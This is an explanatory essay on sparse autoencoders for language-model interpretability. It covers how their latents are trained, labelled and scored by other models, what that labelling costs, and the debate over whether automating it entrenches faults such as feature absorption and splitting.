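# Automating interpretability on contested foundations: the case of sparse autoencoders

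## How sparse autoencoders are trained and how their units are labelled by machine

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters. Training sets these parameters, and nobody can tell what the network does by looking at them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: take the network apart into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis.

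The field's most popular tool for taking models apart has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the internal activity of the model they want to understand. An SAE splits that activity into many thousands of units, far too many for people to examine, so researchers have other language models write a short label for each unit. There are now millions of these labels.

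Researchers disagree about whether an SAE's units are the ones the model itself computes with. One argument against automating the work is that it produces more output from a doubtful method and hides errors in the method's basic assumptions. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on the mechanics, particularly what SAE training rewards and what is compared when a label is scored.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

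A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with 16 layers, a layer's output for one token is a list of 2,048 numbers. Such a list is also a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and when interpretability researchers talk about "directions" in a model, they mean directions in this space.

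The obvious way to analyse a layer is to examine its list of numbers one entry at a time. In a layer where the architecture treats entries separately, each entry is a neuron. Some neurons are easy to understand, such as those that detect curves in vision models, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. Knowing that one is active isn't enough to tell which of its triggers was in the text.

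The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property or concept that a model represents internally, such as the text being in French. The hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of directions that are almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up a trace of it.

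A network can tolerate interference between features because most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five artificial features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

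Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an even smaller case that one can check by hand. Take two features, each either on (1) or off (0), and store both in a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

If h is 1, the first feature is on; if h is −1, the second is on; and if h is 0, neither is taken to be on. This rule fails only when both features are on, because they then cancel. If each is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. A network that stored only the first feature would get the second wrong once in 100. Sharing h between the two features therefore causes far fewer errors, but only if the readout can treat positive and negative values differently. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

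None of this proves that large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence, because they can arise even when features don't overlap. If a network stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to its two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice.

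### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does hold more features than dimensions, older statistical methods such as principal component analysis cannot list them all, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder has no such limit. It takes in an activation vector h and computes a strength for each of its n units:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here W and b are parameters that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

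ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction in the model's activation space, and c is a constant offset. The units are called latents, so zᵢ is the activation of latent i. The set of directions d₁ to dₙ is called the dictionary.

Training adjusts all these parameters to make the following quantity small, averaged over the activations that the model produces on a large body of ordinary text:

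loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared error is smaller when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The sum multiplied by λ is the sparsity penalty. It grows with the total activity of the latents, so training tends towards solutions in which only a few latents are active on each token and the rest are zero. The researcher picks λ, and a higher value gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

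The loss has no term for whether a person could understand a latent or for how the model later uses the activation. Researchers hope that a sparse and accurate description of the activations will turn out to consist of the model's own features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) uses publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. Each SAE has 131,072 latents, 64 times the layer's 2,048 dimensions, and at most 32 of them can be active on any one token. The SAE therefore describes the layer's activations on each token as a mixture of at most 32 directions.

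These SAEs are of a newer type than the one described by the formula above. The penalty in that formula shrinks the strengths even of latents that should be active, so the reconstructions come out too weak. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths on each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, below which the latent stays at zero. Some latents also stop becoming active during training and never recover. Shi and colleagues report that these "dead" latents can make up 90% of a very wide dictionary, and that a better training recipe reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

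Much of the literature calls latents "features". Sharkey and colleagues explain that many researchers now prefer "latent" because "feature" has come to have several meanings. A more substantive reason to keep the words apart is that the researcher chooses the number of latents before training. A dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million are ever active, and neither figure is the number of concepts in the model.

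Linear probes, which also work on activations, come up repeatedly in the arguments about SAEs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations together with labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, to predict one property. It needs no dictionary, but it detects only the property the researcher chose in advance. Its success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

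Steering means altering the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a direction, such as a latent's dᵢ, at every token. Andrylie and colleagues steered Llama with latents that are active mainly on text in one language and found that this could shift its output towards that language.

### From a latent to a label

Training an SAE produces latents that are numbered but not labelled. To learn what latent 6,680 responds to, someone has to look at text on which it is active and work out what the passages have in common. Researchers first gave this job to a language model to explain neurons, before SAEs were in wide use. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (May 2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of the much older GPT-2. OpenAI, where they worked, released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged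 that GPT-4 still did worse at the task than people. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the explanation captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons (under 2%), which is roughly what one would expect if most neurons are polysemantic.

The pipeline for labelling SAE units that others have since built on comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes this open-source pipeline, which collects text that activates a unit, prompts a model for a label and scores the label.

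To collect examples, researchers run the model and its SAE over a large sample of text and record where each latent is active. One study used a sample of 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in that sample, so there were no examples to show the labelling model.

For every remaining latent, the pipeline puts 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each into a prompt. Delimiters mark the tokens on which the latent was active, and a number after each excerpt gives the activation strength. The model must concisely describe what the excerpts have in common, and may ignore uninformative ones. The prompt includes solved examples. In one, the marked words belong to the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

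Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to write the labels. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, did not score much higher, and both models' labels were about as good as a human's.

The choice of excerpts can greatly affect a label's accuracy. When the labelling model was given only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it described one latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given excerpts from the whole range of strengths, it added colloquial uses such as "buff" and the name "Buffy", and the label's accuracy on the detection test, described below, rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, however, the strongest excerpts gave a clear label about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89, while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54, little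 better than chance. Paulo and colleagues recommend the wider sample because it gives more accurate labels on average, though not for every latent.

### Scoring the label

A plausible label can be wrong, so the pipeline tests each one on text that the labelling model has not seen. Bills and colleagues introduced the original test, called simulation, in which a second language model receives the label and a passage of text and predicts how active the unit will be on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if the label does not help predict them.

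Simulation is demanding and slow because it needs a prediction for every token. To save money, researchers usually ran it on a small number of passages weighted towards strong activations, so they mostly did not test whether a label also fits text that does not activate the unit. Paulo and colleagues argue that the more important question for SAEs is whether a latent activates at all, since it is at zero on nearly all text. A good label should let a reader tell the passages that activate the latent from those that do not.

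The detection score used by Paulo and colleagues measures how well a model can use a latent's label to identify the excerpts that activate it. Suppose the label is "names of chess pieces". The scoring model receives the label and 20 excerpts, of which 10 activated the latent and 10 did not, and has to sort them. If it correctly accepts 9 of the 10 activating excerpts and correctly rejects 8 of the 10 others, it has judged 17 of 20 correctly, and the detection score is 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5. The excerpt it missed may mean that the label is too narrow, and the two it wrongly accepted may mean that the label is too broad. In their experiments, Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts of each sort and drew the activating ones equally from ten bands of strength, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

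Fuzzing applies the same test to individual words. Some words in each excerpt are marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marked words fit the label. If the label is about positions in American football, an excerpt with "tight end" marked should pass, while one about line coaches with "about" and "men" marked should fail.

A label can score well on one test and poorly on another. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scoring model matched marked words such as "is" to it. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because nearly any English sentence contains such a verb and the label did not specify which ones activated the latent. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scoring model could distinguish a web address from other text but could not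 identify where in the address the latent was active. Paulo and colleagues therefore advise using more than one score.

They also had people grade how well 81 labels fitted about 700 excerpts. The rank correlation between these grades and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so fuzzing did better than simulation and detection did about as well, though both take less compute. On the Gemma dictionary the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, against 0.51 on both for labels assigned at random. These scores grade the label and, as Shi and colleagues point out, do not measure whether it names a unit that the model uses.

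### What it costs, and at what scale

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million latents costs only $200. Most of the money goes on checking the labels. The table shows their estimates of the cost of scoring labels for 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each, with an open model and with a commercial one as the judge.

| Score | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
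| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities that the scoring model assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which providers of leading closed models do not release. Anyone relying on such a model would therefore have had to pay the price in the bottom row. Even with Llama as the judge, scoring a label by detection costs nearly 30 times as much as generating it. Still, EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could label 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

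Andrylie and colleagues reported what they spent on labelling latents from the 16 dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B. The dictionaries contain about two million latents in total, and a statistical filter picked out 540 that are active mainly in a single language. GPT-4.1 wrote labels for these and then scored them on detection and fuzzing, with 100 examples for each score. The labels cost about $5 and the scoring about $45, or a little over nine cents per latent in total. At that rate, all two million would have cost around $194,000. At the table's prices for Llama 3.1 70B, labels and both scores for the same two million would cost about $27,000, which a modest research grant could cover.

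Two million latents is not a large collection by current standards. Google's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, contains more than 400 SAEs, and training them took over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor in December 2025. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), it includes SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

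Summarising the text that most strongly activates a latent is still a prominent way to label latents, but newer methods do not use this text. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a latent's direction into a language model's activations and train that model to describe the direction in words. Once trained, the model needs no example text. Labels from their best version, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed with the existing labels for 56% of a broad sample of latents it had not been trained on. For a version built on the one-billion-parameter model, agreement was between 4% and 17%, depending on the layer. Language models had produced the existing labels, both those used for training and those used for testing, by summarising activating text.

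## The argument against scaling up, and three kinds of error

Labels are now so cheap that researchers can plan to label every latent in a model. Paulo and colleagues expected that this would mean hundreds of millions or even billions of latents for the larger Llama models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls automated analysis of this kind a prerequisite for comprehensive oversight of AI models. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a programme of automated tools to make AI systems safer and help people control them.

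The argument against scaling up doesn't depend on the labels being bad. It goes like this:

1. Researchers dispute whether a dictionary's latents are the units that the model itself computes with.
2. Automated labelling takes the dictionary as given, and label scores would look good even if the dictionary were wrong.
3. More labels therefore add volume and apparent confidence without testing the foundation, and they take effort away from testing it.
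4. Conceptual work would expose a fault in the foundation, but people do that work and delegated systems do not.

The conclusion is that automating now risks entrenching the error, if there is one.

The argument presented here combines claims from several sources, and no single author makes all of it. Some of the people making these claims want to repair the automated pipeline rather than stop it.

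### Who holds which premise

Premise 1, that the status of latents is in dispute, has the widest support. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an SAE gives only one of many possible decompositions of a model's activity, so finding it doesn't settle what the mechanism is. The paper recommends treating the unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a latent or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, goes much further. It blames the field's poor record on a "flawed foundational assumption" and suggests that models may not run on a neat set of human-understandable concepts. It notes that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. The argument against scaling up needs only the weaker claim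 that the status of latents is an open question.

The main source for premise 2, that scores would look good even for a wrong dictionary, is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which reports that SAEs for networks with random weights often get label scores similar to those for trained networks. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the pipeline as a loop in which language models both write the explanations and grade them. They made a reference set of 233 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 for Gemma 2 9B, and one team member, helped by a language model, decided what, if anything, was wrong with each. Fixed thresholds, applied without human judgement, classified 58% of the latents with no coherent pattern as well explained. The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, because the reference set rests largely on one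 person's judgement.

Premise 3 makes one claim about evidence and another about effort. The claim about evidence follows from premise 2, because if one score can't detect a wrong dictionary, a million scores of the same kind can't either. The premise also assumes that people will feel more confident anyway, which is a plausible guess about psychology. The nearest source for the claim about effort is AI Frontiers, which warns against overinvesting in mechanistic interpretability to the neglect of better ideas. But that warning is about the whole field, and automation might just as well free researchers from labelling by hand. Labelling also costs too little to take much money away from other work.

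Premise 4, that only people do the conceptual work, has the least support. Kim and colleagues argue that human oversight remains essential, but their three experts looked through latents in a visual interface and sorted them into five categories, which is closer to quality control than to rethinking what a latent is. In forum discussions, some researchers have argued for the stronger view that interpretability needs much better theory before anyone automates it, and that theory will be harder to automate than labelling. This is partly a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, and such predictions can go out of date quickly.

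### Label, dictionary and paradigm errors

"The error" in this argument could be at least three different things. A label error is a wrong or incomplete description of a latent. A dictionary error is a latent, or a set of latents, that doesn't match a unit the model uses, however good the label. A paradigm error is a false assumption shared by every dictionary of this kind, such as the assumption that the model's computation consists of sparse linear features. As a rough test, a label error can be fixed by changing the description, a dictionary error requires changing the particular dictionary, and a paradigm error requires changing the whole approach.

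In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels that EleutherAI's pipeline gave to 50 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The pipeline had labelled one latent as responding to the preposition "on", but it actually responded to nouns related to television. The labelling model had presumably seen a lot of text like "on TV". An AI agent that could test its guesses on new sentences found the right description without any change to the dictionary, so this was clearly a label error. Correcting the label doesn't show that the dictionary is right, though, because Gemma may not use a unit for television nouns.

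The distinction is harder to draw for a latent that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found in another dictionary for the same model. It is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", indicates the initial S in that word instead. They call this feature absorption, and it happens because the sparsity penalty favours using one latent where two would otherwise be active.

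This is a dictionary error, although it resembles a label error because "starts with S" is too broad. The model can spell "short", and a linear probe picks up the first letter of "short" from the activations just as it does for other words. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the second latent, that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter. So the dictionary has split something that the model seems to treat as one thing into two latents. Correcting the label to "starts with S, except 'short'" would make it accurate, and it would probably score well, but the dictionary error would be harder to notice.

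It isn't clear whether a label should describe what a latent detects or the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In a forum discussion of *A is for Absorption*, one of the researchers explained that a latent can detect "starts with S, but not 'snake' or 'sun'" while the direction it adds still represents "starts with S".

Absorption is also hard to classify as a dictionary error or a paradigm error. Chanin and colleagues found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and suspect that changing the size or the sparsity won't fix it. They also produced it with artificial data in which every feature was a sparse linear direction, so a dictionary can be wrong even when the usual assumption about features is true. In that case the false assumption is a different shared one, that the sparsest description is the one the model uses. Absorption is a dictionary error if a better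 training recipe can get rid of it, and a paradigm error if no method that rewards sparsity can.

A pair of latents can also have a problem that neither shows alone. One expert working with Kim and colleagues noticed a latent that responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that responded only to "state". Both had faithful labels, but the expert judged the boundary arbitrary because the first latent seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". "State" may deserve its own latent because it is a common word with meanings of its own, although that wouldn't explain why the "sta" latent skips it. Whether or not the split is justified, the pipeline can't assess it because it scores labels one latent at a time.

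Some errors can't be classified from the labels alone, without knowing more about the model. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that latents with labels about content often fail to respond to the same content in another language or script, even though the labels are largely accurate for the text that activates the latents most strongly. If the model has a separate feature for each language, the error is in the labels, which should have mentioned the language. If the model has one feature that covers all languages, the error is in the dictionary, which has split that feature up.

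The clearest candidate for a paradigm error comes from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges some concepts along curves and curved surfaces. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. The model also seems to use these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved its activations from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, its output probabilities changed smoothly.

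An SAE rebuilds activations from straight directions, so it often covers a curve with many latents, each active on one stretch. If the days of the week lie on a loop, a latent could be accurately labelled "Wednesday" and help to rebuild the activations well. But no single latent's label would describe the loop, and a second SAE might divide it in different places. Better labels wouldn't reveal the loop, and neither would another dictionary if researchers still read it one direction at a time.

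SAEs can still be useful, according to Bhalla and colleagues. If the reconstruction is good, the latents must together preserve the shape, and researchers can look for groups of latents that belong together by studying which ones tend to be active on the same tokens and which tend not to be. Bhalla and colleagues consider this method unreliable but the best option until someone develops better tools. On this view the mistake is to treat each latent as a concept. The usual automated labelling pipeline does this, so the criticism is more serious for automated labelling than for SAEs.

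### Paradigms, anomalies and the second wave

The term "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools for solving them. Anomalies are particularly worrying puzzles, and a crisis arises when scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can solve them. Outside a crisis, scientists do what Kuhn called normal science, which takes the paradigm's assumptions for granted, and labelling latents is an example.

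In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) uses Kuhn's terms to describe the recent history of mechanistic interpretability. He thinks the field has always had a paradigm, because it took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and its close relative, connectionism. He sees two smaller paradigms within that one and calls them waves.

In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for meaning in individual neurons, and simply showing that a network contained interpretable structure counted as a contribution. Polysemantic neurons did not fit this approach and led to a crisis. The crisis began to ease in 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* argued that features overlap, and sparse autoencoders soon offered a way to separate them.

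The second wave of research, which focuses on latents, has built up its own anomalies. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries miss features, and the latents in large ones turn out not to be basic units. Absorption suggests that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise, and using latents for practical tasks has had mixed results. Sharkey thinks a crisis began in early 2025, finally triggered by negative results from Google DeepMind's team. He calls his account "vague and handwavy", and says that good work within the second wave continues.

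Not everyone accepts this picture, though much of the disagreement is about terminology. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an earlier post that also draws on Kuhn, warns that researchers without a paradigm can reach incompatible conclusions from the same data. One commenter on Sharkey's post asked what word he would use instead of "pre-paradigmatic" for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm. Sharkey had already said that researchers needn't be happy with the paradigm they have, and that the field might well count as pre-paradigmatic if viewed as a branch of machine learning.

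Sharkey suggests that parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's parameters instead of its activations, may be part of what should come next. The commenter Adam Shai objected that almost the same case could be made, word for word, for the old method, and he rewrote part of the post with "activation" in place of "parameter" to show this. Sharkey replied that he hadn't called parameter decomposition a new wave, and that a method designed to fix the second wave's anomalies will naturally resemble that wave. If Shai is right, the new method could share a false assumption with the old one.

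*Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a song that mocks sparse coding among other methods, rejects the gloomier reading. It argues that interpretability researchers do more hand-wringing than researchers in any other field of AI, but that their field is in no worse shape than the others.

If Sharkey is right about the crisis, that counts somewhat against the argument's conclusion. Language models have been labelling units in bulk since 2023, and researchers still openly doubted SAEs two years later.

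### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would fail if the dispute were settled in favour of the latents. That would require separately trained SAEs to keep finding the same latents, and changes to a latent to alter the model's later computation as its label predicts. Agreement between SAEs wouldn't be enough because, as Hu and colleagues stress, a model can represent information that it doesn't use. They also cite evidence that individual latents can vary from one SAE to another while the wider subspaces they occupy stay the same.

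Defenders of SAEs can also accept the premise but deny that it matters much. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are powerful for finding unknown concepts, even if they work less well for acting on known ones. If researchers use a latent only as a lead and then check it by other means, it doesn't have to match a unit of the model.

The obvious test of premise 2 is a null baseline, in which the same procedure is run where there is nothing learned to find. If label scores fell sharply there, they would be better evidence for the dictionary than the premise implies. So far the results mostly support the premise, including the work on random networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that random baselines stayed competitive with a fully trained SAE on four standard measures. But a null baseline tests only for gross failure. To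 find out whether scores can detect a subtler fault such as absorption, researchers would have to plant a known fault in a dictionary and see whether the scores drop.

Premise 3 could be much harder to defend if large-scale labelling revealed even one fault in a dictionary that a small sample would have missed. Such a case is plausible, since on Kuhn's account anomalies emerge through normal science. Chanin and colleagues surveyed hundreds of SAEs, but they found absorption by comparing latents with a linear probe for first letters, not by reading labels. The claim about effort needs different evidence, such as figures on how researchers divide their time before and after they automate labelling.

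Premise 4 would be weakened if a research agent, given an SAE and no hint of a problem, correctly reported a fault in the dictionary or in the assumptions behind it. Correcting a label like "on" wouldn't count. The premise also compares agents with people, whose record is mixed. Another commenter on Sharkey's post called the failure of latents unsurprising and complained that the field had taken so long to draw attention to it. A fair test would give people and agents the same faulty dictionary and the same amount of time.

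## What is disputed about the foundations of sparse autoencoders

The dispute about latents (premise 1) comes partly from confusing two claims. The weak claim is that language models represent some concepts as directions in their activations. The strong claim, which researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, is that a model's whole computation consists of such directions and that each one stands for something a person could understand. If this were true, a long enough list of directions would describe the model completely.

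The weak claim has good support. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the models' weights to find the ten output tokens each latent promotes most. They counted a latent as coherent if those tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and the latent's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they switched off 100 coherent latents per layer and compared each with an incoherent latent active at the same position. Switching off the coherent latent had the larger effect on its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

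Only about a quarter of the latents for the Gemma 2 models passed the coherence test, though that share depends on the cut-offs Liu and Deng chose. The others may still be meaningful. A latent could stand for a theme that no small group of tokens expresses, or it could influence which earlier words the next layer attends to. A label that only summarises activating text would miss that influence.

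Some of the best-known objections to the strong claim come from a researcher who works on SAEs. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model has variables like this, looking at the text that activates them may not explain them. Information can also be implicit in a system's computation without being stored explicitly. For example, a chess program that searches many moves ahead may choose a move because of the search as a whole, with no single internal variable that represents the reason. Even when a direction does exist, finding it may not answer the main question. We could find a direction for Arabic text without learning whether the model recognises Arabic by its alphabet or by its grammar.

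These objections show that such cases are possible, but don't establish that language models contain many of them. They matter because one proposed safety strategy is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. Finding one dangerous feature requires only the weak claim, but declaring a model safe because the list contains none requires something close to the strong claim, as well as a way to tell when the list is complete. Anthropic believed that its dictionary of 34 million latents was orders of magnitude short of complete. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Anthropic gave no precise account of what a complete set would be.

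### One activation, several descriptions

Even if a model does use sparse linear features, an SAE may not find them. Suppose that a model represents "blue" as the direction (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square produces the activation (1, 1). Suppose also that the dictionary has a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two. There are then two simple ways to rebuild the activation:

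1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 1), with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2

1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (1, 1), with a penalty of 1.41

Here the penalty, before multiplying by λ, is the sum of the strengths. Both reconstructions are accurate, so the error term doesn't distinguish them, but the penalty is lower for the single "blue square" latent. Training therefore favours the composite over its parts, even though the model in this example has no separate unit for blue squares. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but its training still favours the composite because it uses one of the k places instead of two.

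Counting active latents doesn't always decide between two descriptions either. The activation (2, 1) is twice "blue" plus "square", but it is also "blue" plus 1.41 times the composite. Both descriptions are accurate and use two latents. Someone reading the labels would see "blue" and "square" in the first description, and "blue" and "blue square" in the second.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states a mathematical condition that rules out this ambiguity. The condition uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one is a combination of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different exact descriptions with at most m active latents each. In the example, any two directions are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. The guarantee therefore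 covers only descriptions with one active latent, and (2, 1) needs two.

Nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary in practice, and real SAEs don't rebuild activations exactly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions. It adds that the usual encoder, a single matrix multiplication followed by a simple cut-off, is probably too weak to find the best sparse description even when the dictionary is known.

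Recovering the right dictionary is harder than describing an activation with a given one. Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction alone can't distinguish between rival dictionaries. They also caution that the negative theorems establish failures within specified mathematical models and don't prove that every trained dictionary has them.

### Splitting, absorption and missing features

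Researchers have found three recurring faults in real dictionaries, and all three follow from the training loss.

Feature splitting happens when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. In one early case, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters. With more latents, each can fit its own part of the data more closely, which lowers the reconstruction error. Using one narrow latent is also sparser than using a general and a specific one together. Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L", and either version could be useful.

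Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that splitting probably doesn't show that models fail to represent general categories alongside specific ones. He proves that, in a dictionary that minimises the standard loss, no latent is active only when another latent is. Such a dictionary can't have both a latent for base64 in general and one for "digits in base64", because the second would be active only when the first was. The method therefore splits hierarchies whether or not the model represents the general category.

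Feature absorption, as in the "starts with S" latent that isn't active on "short", follows from the same arithmetic as the blue square. If (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for everything else about the word "short", the word produces (1, 1). A single latent along (0.71, 0.71) again reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.41. A "blue square" latent has to be added to the dictionary, because squares that aren't blue still need their own latent. But "short" always starts with S, so (0, 1) never occurs alone, and the composite latent can replace the one for (0, 1) without increasing the number of latents.

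Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one feature occurs only together with another. In the Gemma dictionary, the "short" latent had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

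A dictionary can miss features simply because it has a limited number of latents and its loss is an average over a large body of text. A latent for something rare or faint may reduce the error too little to be learned. The activity it would have explained then stays in the reconstruction error, where no label describes it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found a latent for the phrase "make sure" in a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents, but nothing similar in one with 768. On text where that latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice the larger one's rise of 0.29.

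### Larger dictionaries don't settle on fixed units

If small dictionaries miss features, larger ones might eventually contain them all. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs were approaching a unique and complete set of atomic units, which don't break down into smaller ones. They used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

The first method, SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it gets worse, the latent duplicates information already there. To sort latents quickly, the researchers compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve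 the reconstruction. In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with the dictionary half its size.

Many of the other latents were more specific versions of ones in the smaller dictionary, as feature splitting would predict. But some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, which suggested that they were composites like "blue square". To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a mixture of about four of its 2,304 units. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

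These breakdowns are informative. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The experiment also can't rule out that GPT-2 has a unit for Einstein. A model could have a separate direction for Einstein that lies near those for science and Germany because the concepts are related.

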